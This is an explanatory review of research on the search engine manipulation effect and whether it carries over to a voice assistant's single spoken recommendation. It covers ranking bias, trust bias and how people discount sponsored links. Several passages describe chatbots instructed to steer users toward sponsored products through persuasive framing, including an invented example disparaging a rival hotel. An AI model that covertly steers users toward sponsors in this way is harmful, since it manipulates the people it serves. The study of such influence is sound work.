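# Does the search engine manipulation effect carry over to a single spoken recommendation from an AI assistant?

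## What are a ranked list, a sponsored link and a single spoken recommendation?

The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) is the shift in people's preferences caused by placing search results that favour one side at the top. Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson described it in 2015 after experiments with undecided voters in the United States and India. Epstein (2023) later reprinted the paper with testimony to the US Senate. Those experiments used pages of links, but people now put many questions to voice assistants, software such as Alexa or a chatbot's voice mode that answers spoken questions aloud. A voice assistant often gives only one answer, with no visible ranking. It is therefore unclear whether the 2015 effect still operates there, whether some other influence replaces it, and whether people can allow for that influence as some do for paid links.

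### One request, four answers

Suppose someone wants a hotel for the weekend in a town with two dozen of them, including the Bellevue and the Station Hotel (both invented).

If the person types the request into an ordinary search engine, they get a page of links, each with a name, an address and a line or two of text. They can open several, compare prices, skip the top one or go on to the next page, but most people don't go far. In an analysis of about 300 million clicks that Epstein and Robertson cite, roughly a third went to the first result. Part of the reason is position bias, the tendency to look at and choose higher-placed items whatever their quality. The reader can see every hotel on the page, but not why the Bellevue is above the Station Hotel or what other order the engine might have shown. Epstein and Robertson make the same point about political results when they write that it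 is "the pattern of rankings that people cannot see".

The same page may also carry sponsored links, which are results whose owners have paid for their place. These are usually labelled, so a reader who notices the label on the Bellevue knows that its owner paid for the top spot. The reader can still compare it with the unpaid hotels on the page. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, note that people can scroll past sponsored links, install an ad blocker or learn to recognise them, though many still struggle to tell which results are advertisements.

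In 2014 Google began placing a box with a single answer above its results, often with a link to the source. Epstein, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)*, describe a box that appeared in October 2017 when one of them typed "google play vs spotify". The answer in the box was that Google's own music service was better, with a link to a *Business Insider* article. A box for the weekend trip might name the Bellevue as the best hotel in town and link to a travel magazine. The reader can check the magazine or look at the ordinary list below the box, but many people may not. The same paper cites figures showing that 43.9% of searches ended without a click in 2016 and 64.8% in 2020.

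The last version is a spoken sentence: "Try the Bellevue, it has rooms from Friday." This is a single recommendation. It offers one option, and a traveller who rejects it hears no alternative unless they ask. In *Browsing with Alexa*, Natale and Cooke (2020) point out that a keyword brings up many sources in Google's search engine but often just one, from Wikipedia, in Google Assistant. They treat this narrowing as a property of voice, not just a designer's choice, because reading several answers aloud takes time. They add that users get no sign of the narrowing. In *Towards Detecting and Mitigating Cognitive Bias in Spoken Conversational Search*, Ji, Pathiyan Cherumanal and colleagues (2024) observe that speech is linear, so listeners may struggle to keep up, and that it lacks the bold type and source credits that help people on a screen.

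### Bias in the order and bias in the content

Ranking bias means favouring one side through the order of a fixed set of results, without changing their content. For example, the Bellevue moves from ninth place to first, while all two dozen hotels stay on the page with their own descriptions. Content bias means favouring one side through what the system's output includes or omits. For example, the Station Hotel is missing from the results, or is described as noisy in the answer box.

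*Quantifying Search Bias* (2017), a study of political searches on Twitter, formally makes a similar distinction. Its "input bias" is the combined bias of all the items that match a query, before ranking. Its "ranking bias" is the bias that the ranking system adds, and its "output bias" is the total bias in the ranked list the user receives.

That scheme helps explain what happens in a voice assistant. Suppose the assistant finds two dozen hotels, ranks them internally and reads out only the top one. The listener hears a single hotel, so there is no order to vary in what they hear. If a programmer moves the Bellevue from second place to first in the hidden list, the listener hears the name of a different hotel. A change of order inside the system therefore reaches the user as a change of content.

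Within each of Epstein and Robertson's SEME experiments, everyone could read the same 30 results, spread over five pages of six, and only the order differed between groups. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017) call this variable "ranking bias" in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*. The main difficulty in applying the finding to speech is that a single spoken answer has no order to vary while the content stays fixed, so the 2015 design can't be repeated. An experimenter can only change which option the assistant names, or what it says about that option. Epstein and colleagues use a separate name, the answer bot effect, for the shift in preferences that follows from a biased direct answer, whether shown in a box or spoken by an assistant.

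Masking a bias means mixing in an item that favours the other side, so that the bias is harder to notice. On a page of results, this takes one swap, such as putting a glowing review of the Station Hotel in third or fourth place. A single spoken reply contains only one item, so to mask a spoken bias, Epstein and colleagues had people ask four or six questions and slanted the second answer the other way.

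### Placement, active persuasion and discounting

Bias can be in the ranking or the content, and product recommendations also differ in how hard the system sells. Placement promotes an option only by its position and describes it neutrally, while active persuasion promotes it by how the assistant describes it and its rivals. Salvi and colleagues built a chatbot for choosing e-books that worked in both ways. Under placement, sponsored books kept their original descriptions but came first in a row of suggestions that the user could swipe through. Under active persuasion, the row looked the same, but the chatbot's language model had instructions to nudge people toward the sponsored books.

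In the hotel example, placement would mean the assistant says "The Bellevue, three stars, near the station" first, then lists the other hotels in the same flat tone. Active persuasion would be closer to "You said you wanted quiet, and the Bellevue is perfect for that; guests at the Station Hotel complain about the trains."

Placement is the closest thing in a conversation to ranking bias, but the concept fits awkwardly when the assistant names only one hotel. Leaving out every rival is also content bias, even if the wording is neutral, so the two categories overlap. Active persuasion avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on a list.

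Discounting means giving a result or recommendation less weight because one knows or suspects why it is there. The label on a sponsored link makes this fairly easy, because the reader can discount the Bellevue and take the next hotel at face value. An article in ProMarket contrasts the older arrangement of separate sources, where consumers could at least in principle decide how much weight each deserved, with a chatbot that offers one continuous story about what to buy. Salvi and colleagues write that in conversation the boundary between advertisement and answer "dissolves", because the model that answers the question also picks and frames the products.

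An assistant could say "sponsored" aloud, and a listener could then discount the reply. But the listener would have to discount the whole reply, which offers no alternative. If the assistant doesn't say "sponsored", the listener has to become suspicious unprompted, and even a suspicious listener can't tell which hotel the assistant would otherwise have named.

### How to measure the shift

The SEME literature mostly reports one number, vote manipulation power (VMP). It is the percentage increase in the number of people choosing the favoured side after the manipulation:

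VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is the number of people who chose the favoured side before they saw the biased material, and x′ is the number who chose it afterwards. *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, a recent paper on exposure across several websites, defines the measure in almost the same words.

Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, applied the formula to opinions, under the shorter name "manipulation power". One of their topics was whether artificial intelligence is useful or dangerous. Two groups, totalling 246 people, saw search results biased in opposite directions. Before searching, 124 people chose the view that their results would favour, and afterwards 155 did. The formula divides the increase of 31 people by the original 124, which gives 25.0%. Support among all 246 people rose from 50.4% to 63.0%, an increase of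 12.6 percentage points.

Both figures are correct. The shift in percentage points equals the VMP multiplied by the share of people who supported the candidate the results favoured at the start. In a group that begins evenly split, that share is one half, so the shift is half the VMP. Epstein and colleagues give the example of a VMP of 39%, where 19.5 of 100 undecided voters who would have split 50 to 50 change sides. With three candidates, the starting share is closer to a third, so the gap between the two figures is larger. In the Indian experiment of 2015, 728 of 2,150 people backed the candidate their results would favour before searching and 805 did so afterwards, which is a VMP of 10.6% and a shift of 3.6 points.

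Zweig argues in *Watching the watchers* that a VMP of 25% should not be read as "a quarter of people changed their minds". The measure adds together the effect of pushing one group toward one candidate and another group toward the rival, whereas a real manipulator would push in only one direction. The misreading is easy to make, and Epstein and Robertson themselves at one point describe VMP as the proportion of undecided voters who can be swayed.

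The VMP can hide a large difference between the biased groups, as it did in the first experiment of 2015. That experiment used two Australian politicians, Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott, and had 34 people in each biased group. Gillard's support rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose results favoured her, and Abbott's rose from 23 to 24 in the other. Together that is 31 before and 46 after, for a VMP of 48.4%.

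Zweig is right about the gloss and the lopsidedness. But they affect the election arithmetic less than it seems, because each person who changes sides moves the margin by two votes. In an evenly split two-candidate group, the VMP equals the winning margin after the switch. The 19.5 switchers above produce a result of 69.5 to 30.5, a margin of 39 points.

A small starting number can also inflate the VMP without limit. Epstein and colleagues report a VMP of 300% for a subgroup of eight people, and flag it as doubtful. In a group that size, the number must have risen from one to four or from two to eight.

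Percentage points are usually safer for comparing a list with a spoken answer, because shopping experiments often have no "before" figure to use as x in the formula. Salvi and colleagues, for example, made a random fifth of their books sponsored and measured how far the share of sponsored choices rose above the 20% expected by chance.

### What "carries over" could mean

Someone who says that SEME carries over to a single spoken recommendation may mean that the same mechanism is at work. In their 2017 paper, Epstein and colleagues wrote that SEME exerts its influence "largely through order effects". If order is the mechanism, we don't need an experiment to know that a reply with only one item cannot produce the effect. More loosely, the claim may mean that a habit learned from search carries over. Epstein and Li call SEME "a list effect with a difference" because everyday searches for simple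 facts teach people that the top result is the right one. People who habitually trust whatever a search engine puts first might also trust the only thing an assistant says, but this would have to be tested.

The claim may instead be that one spoken answer sways people about as much as a biased page does, whatever the mechanism. The owner of the Bellevue would care about the size of the effect and not much about how it works. To test this claim, a researcher has to compare people who started out equally undecided and had the same number of options. Otherwise, the two shifts will differ for reasons unrelated to speech.

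The claim may instead be that people fail to notice the influence just as often. Bias on a results page is hard to notice because it lies in the pattern of links, each of which looks ordinary by itself. A single recommendation has no such pattern, but the listener also has nothing to compare it with, a point Epstein and colleagues make about people who saw one answer box. How often people notice the influence has to be measured separately from how much it changes their choices, because a traveller may realise that the assistant is pushing the Bellevue and book it anyway, while another may miss the sales pitch and still choose the Station Hotel.

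## What did the experiments on biased search rankings find?

Most of the evidence for SEME comes from one experimental design, which Epstein and Robertson used five times in their 2015 paper, with a total of 4,556 undecided voters. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated each one and said whom they would vote for. They then had up to 15 minutes to research the candidates on Kadoodle, a mock search engine that offered 30 real search results and the web pages they linked to. Finally, they answered the same questions again.

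### The five experiments of 2015

The researchers ran three of the experiments in San Diego, with 102 people in each. They wanted voters without a settled opinion, so they chose an election that few Americans had followed, the 2010 race between Julia Gillard and Tony Abbott to be prime minister of Australia. Participants rated their familiarity with the candidates at 1.4 on average, on a scale from 1 to 10.

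Three independent raters had scored the web pages by how strongly they favoured either candidate. Participants were randomly assigned to three groups. The first group saw the most pro-Gillard pages at the top, the neutral ones in the middle and the most pro-Abbott ones at the bottom. The second saw the reverse order, and a control group saw an order that favoured neither candidate. For the first group, all six links on the opening screen favoured Gillard. The pro-Abbott pages were only a few clicks away, but participants spent most of their time on the first screen.

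In two of the San Diego experiments, the researchers masked the bias by putting one link that favoured the other candidate on the first screen. In one, they swapped the fourth result with the 27th. In the other, they swapped the third with the 28th, which put that link higher. They used this stronger mask again in an online experiment with 2,100 people from all 50 US states. The last experiment took place in India during the 2014 parliamentary election, with 2,150 people who had not yet voted.

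The percentage points in the table come from the paper's vote counts. They show how much the favoured candidate's share of the vote rose across the biased groups.

| Experiment | People | Mask | VMP | Shift in points | Showed no awareness of bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego, unmasked | 102 | None | 48.4% | 22.1 | 75% |
| San Diego, light mask | 102 | 4th and 27th results swapped | 63.3% | 27.9 | 85% |
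| San Diego, stronger mask | 102 | 3rd and 28th results swapped | 36.7% | 16.2 | 100% |
| US online | 2,100 | 3rd and 28th results swapped | 37.1% | 18.6 | 91.4% |
| India, 2014 election | 2,150 | None described | 10.6% | 3.6 | 99.5% |

The San Diego experiments are too small to give a reliable size for the effect. The VMP seems to rise with a light mask and fall with a stronger one, but the three confidence intervals overlap. In the lightly masked experiment, Gillard's support rose from 14 to 22 in the control group, whose results favoured neither candidate. This was not much less than the rise from 16 to 27 in the group whose results favoured her. Epstein and Robertson themselves warned that small samples from one city might have exaggerated the effect.

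The US online experiment is much better evidence. After searching for only about five minutes on average, 69.9% of the pro-Gillard group chose Gillard, compared with 53.9% of the control group and 32.6% of the pro-Abbott group. The order of the search results alone produced a 37-point gap between the two biased groups.

The imbalance that Zweig criticises appears here too. A net 25% of the pro-Gillard group moved to Gillard, but only 13% of the pro-Abbott group moved to Abbott. Zweig suspects that Gillard was simply the stronger candidate, and objects that the researchers never used the control group as a baseline, even though 6% of that group also moved to Gillard.

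The control group's results resolve the objection. If about six points of movement towards Gillard would have happened anyway, the pro-Gillard order added about 18 points and the pro-Abbott order about 19, so the two orders had almost equal effects. The VMP pools the two groups, which cancels the drift because the drift raises one group's figure and lowers the other's by the same amount.

The Indian result was far smaller. The researchers recruited English speakers from 27 of India's 35 states and territories, and ordered the search results to favour Rahul Gandhi, Arvind Kejriwal or Narendra Modi. They did not use a control group this time. Zweig calculates that the rankings swayed 2% to 4% of the people in each group, or 3% to 10% of those who had at first preferred someone else.

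Part of the reason may be that the researchers chose the pages themselves, with what they called a "limited understanding of Indian politics". Midway through the election they hired a local consultant and adjusted the rankings. The VMP was 9.5% before the change and 12.3% after it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Why does the effect shrink when people know the candidates?

The Indian participants knew the three politicians well, rating their familiarity with them between 7.7 and 8.5 out of 10. An American who had never heard of Gillard knew only a short biography and what they read in the next few minutes, so the top-ranked pages supplied most of what they knew about her. An Indian voter had months of news, conversation and campaigning to draw on as well, so the pages would influence that voter less even if both people trusted them equally. Zweig also doubts that most of the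 Indian participants were undecided.

The US online experiment offers some support for this explanation. The VMP was 38.7% among people who rated their familiarity with the candidates below 5, and 19.3% among the rest. In India the gap was much narrower (13.7% against 10.3%) and not statistically significant, but few people there had low familiarity.

Still, India differed from the American experiments in other ways, including a third candidate and researchers who didn't know the country's politics. A better comparison is a search experiment on Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, which Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025) ran in May 2016 and reported in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*. They screened out Americans who had already decided how to vote and analysed 528 of the rest, who rated their familiarity with each candidate at about 8 out of 10.

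Half of the participants searched once, and their VMP was 11.5%. The other half searched three times in a row and answered the voting questions after each search. Each new search was biased in the same direction but mixed new results with ones they had already seen. Their VMP was 14.3% after one search, 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three. In an evenly split group, a VMP of 22.6% is a shift of about 11 percentage points.

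With well-known candidates, a single biased search produced a VMP of roughly 10% to 15% in two very different countries. That is less than half the figure for the Australian candidates, so familiarity is the most likely reason for the drop in India.

The ratings in the Clinton–Trump experiment also changed unexpectedly. Participants already knew both politicians, and among those who searched once, the average impression of the favoured candidate hardly changed, while the average impression of the rival fell by 0.9 on a 10-point scale.

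The experiment has weaknesses. The researchers did not preregister it, meaning they did not publish their hypotheses and analysis plan beforehand. They also randomly dropped 273 of the 801 usable participants to make the groups equal in size, which wasted a third of the data.

Epstein and Li used the same method to study opinions instead of votes, with 1,137 people who said they had no strong beliefs about the topic. The number of people choosing the favoured view rose by 30.9% for fracking (from 136 to 178), 25.0% for artificial intelligence, and 17.8% for whether people are born gay or choose to be (from 135 to 159). In percentage points, the increase was about 15 for fracking and about 10 for the question about being gay.

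The smallest shift was on sexual orientation, the topic participants knew best. They rated their familiarity with the arguments about it at 7.3, compared with about 3 for artificial intelligence and 4 for fracking. This fits the results for elections, though three topics are too few to establish a pattern. Epstein and Li also say that biased results might sway decisions about holidays and cars, but they did not test this.

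### What have other research groups found?

Epstein is the lead author of all the work described so far and of the closest replication. In 2017, Epstein and colleagues repeated the design and found a VMP of 39.0%, almost the same as the 37.1% in the US online experiment. Three of the paper's four authors were at Northeastern University, so the replication did include outside researchers.

These four papers cover about 10,800 participants, about 9,800 of them in search experiments. Epstein's organisation, the American Institute for Behavioral Research and Technology, funded the 2015 study, and its ethics board approved that study and those in the 2024 and 2025 papers. This doesn't make the results wrong, but nearly all of them depend on one team's choices about web pages, raters and questions.

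Other researchers have replicated SEME less often than Epstein and Li's citations suggest. They cite 15 works as full or partial replications, but Epstein is the first author of eight, and some of the 15 are about other things, such as tweets. Of the seven with other first authors, one found no effect of ranking in its main test.

*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) reports a preregistered experiment that analysed data from 364 people with mild opinions on one of five topics, such as whether zoos should exist. Everyone saw ten search results, five on each side. In the most biased condition, all five results for one side ranked above all five for the other. In the least biased condition, the two sides alternated more or less evenly. How much people changed their minds did not differ significantly between conditions. A Bayesian analysis, which weighs the evidence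 for no effect against the evidence for an effect, favoured no effect by more than eight to one.

The main test behind this seemingly clear failure to replicate was a poor one for SEME. Draws and colleagues measured the absolute size of each person's change and ignored its direction, so someone who moved one point towards the view at the top of the list scored the same as someone who moved one point away from it. SEME is a claim about direction, and a biased order could move people towards the favoured view without changing their opinions by more than a balanced order would.

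The researchers found a difference when they analysed direction, though they had not planned this analysis. In the most biased condition, people who saw the supporting results first moved 0.50 points towards support on a seven-point scale, and people who saw the opposing results first moved 0.17 points towards opposition. This is weaker evidence than a planned test would give, but it is consistent with what Epstein and Robertson would predict.

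Draws and colleagues suggest that rank changes opinions mainly by determining what people read. People in the most biased condition mostly opened links near the top, so what they read was lopsided even though the full list was balanced. When supporting results came first, 74% of the pages they opened were supportive, compared with 32% when opposing results came first. Among the 77 people who opened equal numbers from each side, the order made no difference. If this explanation is right, the effect could survive without a list, because an assistant that gives one answer has even more control over what the user hears.

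A study of health searches found a similar effect. Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, asked 60 people to judge whether ten medical treatments worked. Without search results, people were right 43% of the time. When eight of the ten results were correct, accuracy rose to 65%, and when eight were wrong, it fell to 23%.

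This changed the mix of results, not just their order, so it is content bias more than ranking bias. The researchers varied rank separately by placing the first correct result either first or third. In the mostly correct lists, accuracy was 70% when the top result was correct and 59% when the top two were wrong. The overall effect of rank was not statistically significant, though a study of 60 people could easily have missed a modest effect.

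Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, reanalyzed the clicks from that study and found that the last page people opened mattered more than the first. When the results were mostly wrong, people gave the right answer 41% of the time if the last page they opened was correct and 18% of the time if it was wrong. For the first page opened, the figures were 29% and 21%. A belief that the top result is best would not produce this pattern. But some people may have stopped searching when they reached a page that agreed with what they already thought.

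By contrast, Becker's Hospital Review's *Googling medical questions may yield dangerous results* quotes Tilburg University cognitive scientist Henry Brighton as saying that "the ordering is everything" in people's health decisions. The article gives no figures, so it can't settle the disagreement.

*Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024) adds evidence that the order of search results affects people only if they read some of them. Participants saw up to ten results in either a strongly biased or a balanced order. The degree of bias predicted the change in their opinions only in the trials where they clicked on at least one link. Participants chose whether to click, so those who did may already have been more open to persuasion.

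SEME is supposed to work on undecided people, but two studies looked at people who had already taken a side. In *Navigating the Thin Line* (2024), 19% of participants abandoned the search, probably because results that contradicted their views discouraged them. In *Cognitively Biased Users Interacting with Algorithmically Biased Results in Whole-Session Search* (2024), Wang and Liu had 1,321 people run three searches each on topics such as school uniforms. Most of the change in attitudes came during the first search. The Clinton–Trump experiment had a similar pattern, with more than half of the final shift appearing after one search.

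The outside research is strong evidence that one-sided material changes readers' minds. It is weaker evidence that order alone has a large effect, mainly because few outside researchers have repeated the original design, with its long lists and one-sided first page. None of these experiments asked anyone to choose a product, so they provide little evidence about whether a top spot would sell rooms at the Bellevue.

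### Where do the figures of 20% and 80% come from?

Zweig traces two numbers from Epstein's 2015 paper and finds both badly inflated. According to the paper's abstract, biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20% or more, and the text reports shifts of up to 80% in some demographic groups. Press reports and Epstein's later papers often repeat both numbers.

The 20% comes from India, where the measured VMP was 10.6%. The figure rose to 19.8% after Epstein and Robertson removed 56 people they describe as "oppositional". Zweig explains that these people had supported the favoured candidate before searching and abandoned that candidate afterwards. In the original count, 133 people moved towards the favoured candidate and 56 moved away, a net gain of 77. Removing the 56 left only people who moved in the predicted direction or didn't change. The same step would produce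 a positive VMP even if votes had changed at random.

Epstein and Robertson respond that a search company knows a lot about its users and would not send biased rankings to people likely to react against them. That may be true, but the researchers identified these people only from how they voted afterwards. A company would have to identify them in advance, which the researchers did not try to do.

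The 80% figure comes from moderate Republicans in the US online experiment, though Zweig mistakenly places it in the Indian one. Zweig objects that the researchers compared many overlapping groups, and that anyone who checks enough small groups will find an extreme result by chance.

Zweig did not know how many people were in the group, but its size can be inferred from the paper's confidence interval of 62.5% to 97.5%. The interval implies that about 20 people backed the favoured candidate before the search and about 36 did afterwards. By the same method, another high figure, 72.7% for unemployed men in the Indian state of Kerala, represents a rise from 11 people to 19. Neither figure should be used to describe how strongly search results affect voters.

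### Has biased ranking moved votes in real elections?

Epstein and Robertson estimate the largest winning margin that biased rankings could overturn by multiplying three numbers: the share of voters with internet access, the share of those who are undecided, and the VMP. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of them are undecided and the VMP is 25%, the largest margin is 2%. With the VMP measured in India, it falls to just over 0.8%. That would still have been enough to overturn the 2010 Australian election, which the researchers say had a margin of 0.24%.

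But the formula assumes that every undecided voter with internet access searches for the candidates and sees slanted results, and that nothing else can counteract the slant. Brookings' *Can search results swing an election* points out that many voters don't rely on search engines to learn about candidates, and that the effect will vary in strength among those who do. Voters also hear from newspapers, friends and the campaigns.

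Epstein and Li's partial answer is that a candidate can reply to a rival's advertisement with another, but can't buy a second search engine with Google's share of the market. This explains why the influence would be hard to oppose directly, but not whether it outweighs everything else a voter hears. The effect was much smaller in the middle of India's campaign, which suggests that other sources do dilute it.

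In the 2025 paper, Epstein and colleagues reply to critics that the earlier experiments probably understate the effect. Participants in those experiments saw biased results once, for 15 minutes at most, whereas a real search engine could show someone similar results dozens or hundreds of times. The Clinton–Trump data partly support this, since three searches moved more people than one. However, the second search added 5.9 percentage points to the VMP and the third added only 2.4. If the gains keep shrinking like that, hundreds of searches would not do much more than a handful. Over the weeks of a real campaign, people would also see more information from other sources.

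Epstein went much further in his 2023 testimony to the US Senate. He stated that Google "shifted more than 2.6 million votes to Hillary Clinton" in 2016 and warned that it could shift between 6.4 and 25.5 million votes in 2024. Neither figure is a measurement of votes. In the Clinton–Trump experiment, a net of about 11 in every 100 people changed sides after three searches. At that rate, shifting 2.6 million votes would have required about 24 million undecided voters to see results as slanted as those on Kadoodle, in an election in which about 137 million people voted.

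Epstein's team also collects evidence outside the laboratory. Since 2016 it has recorded what search engines and other sites display on the computers of volunteers, including 2,742 voters in ten swing states in 2022. These records can show whether results leaned towards one party, but not whether anyone voted differently because of it, so any estimate of how many votes shifted has to use an effect size from an experiment.

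Google denies that it re-ranks results for political ends. Epstein testified that the political bias in its results disappeared on the day three senators wrote to the company's chief executive, which would suggest that someone controlled it. But a ranking can also favour a candidate without anyone intending it, for example because more websites link to pages that praise that candidate. Epstein and Robertson raise this possibility in the 2015 paper. The ranking would influence voters the same way in either case, so the experiments can't show Google's motives.

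The experiments also don't show whether the influence lasts until polling day. Epstein and Robertson note that attitude changes produced in a laboratory sometimes fade within hours, and that their procedure could not rule this out. Epstein and Li did not try to measure long-term effects either.

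## Why does rank sway people, and how do they treat links they know are paid for?

A hotel placed high on a results page might benefit because more people notice it, or because people think better of it when the search engine puts it first. A single spoken recommendation has no lower places for people to overlook, but people may still trust the assistant's choice.

### How much of the effect is attention?

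Researchers who study clicks often use the examination model, which splits the chance of a click into two parts:

P(click) = P(the person looks at that position) × P(the item appeals once seen)

Suppose 80% of travellers look at the first hotel on a page and 20% look at the ninth. The Bellevue appeals to 10% of the people who see it, and the Station Hotel to 20%. If the Bellevue is first and the Station Hotel ninth, 8% of travellers click on the Bellevue (0.8 × 0.1) and 4% on the Station Hotel (0.2 × 0.2), so the less appealing hotel gets twice as many clicks. If they swap places, the Station Hotel gets 16% and the Bellevue 2%. Either hotel gets four times as many clicks in first place as in ninth, even though it appeals to the same share of the people who see it.

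In this model, position affects only whether people look at a link. If people look at two positions equally often, equally good links in those positions should get equal numbers of clicks.

For *Accurately Interpreting Clickthrough Data as Implicit Feedback* (2005), Joachims, Granka and colleagues tracked the eyes of Cornell University students while they used Google to answer ten questions. The students looked at the first two results almost equally often but clicked on the first far more. To check whether this was only because Google's first result was usually better, the researchers recruited 22 more students and secretly changed the order of the results for some of them. One group saw Google's normal order, another saw the top two results swapped, and a third saw the whole page in reverse order. Judges separately rated how relevant each result looked.

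In the normal and swapped groups combined, students clicked only the first result 20 times and only the second result 4 times when the judges rated the top two equally relevant. Even when the judges preferred the second result, students clicked only the first result 15 times and only the second result 9 times. Joachims and colleagues call this "trust bias".

The numbers are small, and trust is only one possible explanation. Before clicking on the top result, students in the first part of the study had looked at the second one only 57% of the time. In the other cases, they may have trusted Google's order or found a good enough link and stopped looking.

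The students who saw the page in reverse partly made up for the bad order by looking at more results and clicking further down, at an average position of 4.0 instead of 2.7. But they clicked less often, and when they chose from the top five, they chose less relevant results. *In Google we trust* (Pan, Hembrooke and colleagues, 2007) came from largely the same team and used the same three orders. It also found that students favoured higher links even when the descriptions looked less relevant, and that a worse order made students more careful but less successful.

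Limited attention must explain some of rank's influence. In *An eye tracking study of the effect of target rank*, Guan and Cutrell (2007) put the result that people needed low on the first page. People then searched for longer and found it less often, even though they had good reason to look for it.

A later replication with 25 German students suggests that trust in rank has limits (Schultheiß, Sünkler and Lewandowski, 2018, *We still trust in Google, but less than 10 years ago*). Google's best result got about 80% of first clicks when it was at the top and still got about 50% at the very bottom. Position had more influence than relevance on where the students looked, but relevance had much more influence on what they clicked.

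Most of these students were studying library science or a similar subject, so they were probably better at searching than most people. They also rated the relevance of the results themselves after finishing each task, when they knew which links they had chosen and often which page held the answer. This could have made relevance look more important than it was. Still, half of them found the best result in last place, so they weren't just following the order.

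### Does a high rank make people buy?

Travel sites normally put the most popular hotels at the top, so high rank and high sales would go together even if rank had no effect. Ursu (2016), in *The Power of Rankings*, avoided this problem by using data from an experiment in which Expedia showed some customers hotels in random order. The data cover 166,036 searches, about a third of them randomly ordered.

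In the random lists, a hotel in the first five places was about six percentage points more likely to get a click than one below 20th place, after allowing for differences in price, star rating and other features. But once people had clicked on a hotel, its position didn't affect how likely they were to book it. In Expedia's usual order, hotels nearer the top got more clicks and also more bookings per click, probably because Expedia put the more suitable hotels there.

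Ursu also tested whether people clicked near the top to save effort or because they expected better hotels there. Expedia reserves a few places, including the fifth, for discounted offers from a hotel it doesn't name. When an offer takes fifth place, the hotel ranked fifth appears sixth, but its ranking doesn't change. Ursu reasons that this changes the effort of reaching the hotel without changing what people should expect of it. The hotel's chance of a click fell by about two percentage points, so Ursu concludes that effort explains the effect of rank.

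This test is less convincing than the result on bookings. Only about 7% of the random lists had no such offer, and the data don't show whether people clicked on the offer instead. Shoppers may also judge a hotel by how far down the page it is rather than by its rank among the hotels.

The finding on bookings has some limits too. The data include only searches with at least one click, and they overrepresent searches that ended in a booking. People who scroll a long way down may also be keener to book, which could hide a small advantage for hotels at the top. But to stay hidden, that advantage would have to roughly cancel out their keenness at every position in the list.

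The effect of rank also looks smaller when the order is random. The 2018 journal version of *The Power of Rankings* estimates that going one place further down the list costs a shopper $1.92 on average. Ursu cites an earlier estimate of up to $35 from work without random rankings. *Examining the Impact of Ranking on Consumer Behavior and Search Engine Revenue* (2014), based on about a million Travelocity sessions and some randomised experiments, reports that a low position hurts higher-class hotels more.

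A consumer version of SEME would therefore probably work differently from the political one. In Epstein and Robertson's experiments, people who read only the top pages got one side of the argument. The Bellevue's page has the same photographs, price and reviews whether the hotel ranks first or twentieth. A top spot would sell more rooms because more people would open the page, but they would judge the hotel much as they would have if it had ranked lower. To make them like the Bellevue more, a manipulator would have to change what the site says about it, which is content bias.

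### What do people do when they know a link is paid for?

A label on a sponsored link gives people a reason to doubt its high rank. In *An Examination of Searcher's Perceptions of Nonsponsored and Sponsored Links*, Jansen and Resnick (2006) gave 56 people aged 18 to 29 six shopping tasks on pages taken from Google. In half of the tasks, they secretly swapped the five sponsored links with the top five unpaid ones, so that the sponsored links appeared as unpaid results and vice versa. This let them measure the effect of the label separately from the quality of the links.

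Participants looked at the unpaid list first in 82% of the tasks, looked at the sponsored list first in 6%, and scanned both in the rest. They judged 52% of the links that appeared unpaid as relevant, compared with 42% of those that appeared sponsored. The sponsored list's separate position may explain why people looked at it later, but it doesn't easily explain why they rated its links lower.

The discount disappeared when participants opened the pages. They rated the pages behind sponsored links as highly as the others, even though they knew the links were sponsored. Like rank in Ursu's data, the label influenced which pages people opened but had little influence on what they thought of them afterwards. Just over half of the participants opened at least one sponsored page.

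In *The comparative effectiveness of sponsored and nonsponsored links for Web e-commerce queries*, Jansen (2007) compared 8,256 links from Google, Yahoo! and MSN and found that paid links were about as relevant as unpaid ones, if very slightly more so. People who avoided paid links seem to have been reacting to the motive behind them rather than their quality. When Jansen and Resnick asked participants why they avoided sponsored links, the most common reason was lack of trust, though participants gave only a dozen reasons in all.

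People can discount a label only if they notice it and know what it means, and many don't. Jansen and Resnick cite a 2005 survey by the Pew Internet and American Life Project in which only 38% of searchers knew of the distinction between paid and unpaid results, and fewer than 17% said they could always tell them apart. They also cite a 2003 study in which 41% of the links participants selected were paid. The participants had believed that the first page was unbiased and were unhappy to learn that it wasn't.

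The wording of an ad label affects how often people click. Edelman and Gilchrist (2012), in *Advertising disclosures*, randomly varied the labels on search advertisements. People who saw "Paid Advertisement" clicked on 25% fewer advertisements than people who saw "Sponsored link", and 27% fewer than people who saw "Ad". According to CBS News, which covered an early version of the study with 299 participants, the effect was strongest in commercial searches and among people with low incomes, little education or little experience online.

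Google had by then replaced "Sponsored links" with "Ads". If the experiment is right, that change would have made little difference, because the clearer label reduced clicks by about the same amount relative to either of the other two. Edelman and Gilchrist disclose in *Labels and Disclosures in Search Advertising* that Edelman consulted for companies that compete with Google, which is a reason for some caution, but random assignment makes the result harder to dismiss.

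Some of these figures are more than 20 years old, and search pages have changed a lot since then. But the question was still open in 2014, when the US Federal Trade Commission commissioned an experiment on whether people could recognise paid content and whether better labels would help. *Analyzing advertising labels* (Johnson, Jansen and colleagues, 2018) describes the experiment.

### Can people discount rank as well?

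Some people discount links labelled as sponsored, but there is little sign that people discount rank in the same way. Jansen and Resnick asked participants to think aloud and counted their reasons for accepting or rejecting each link. Being sponsored accounted for 26 of the 290 reasons for rejecting sponsored links, while rank accounted for only one of the 671 reasons for rejecting unpaid links.

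The participants rarely gave rank as a reason for accepting a link (27 times out of 774). They mostly talked about titles and summaries. Yet they looked at the first unpaid link 73% of the time and the tenth only 46% of the time, so rank did affect them. But it had no significant effect on which sponsored links they looked at.

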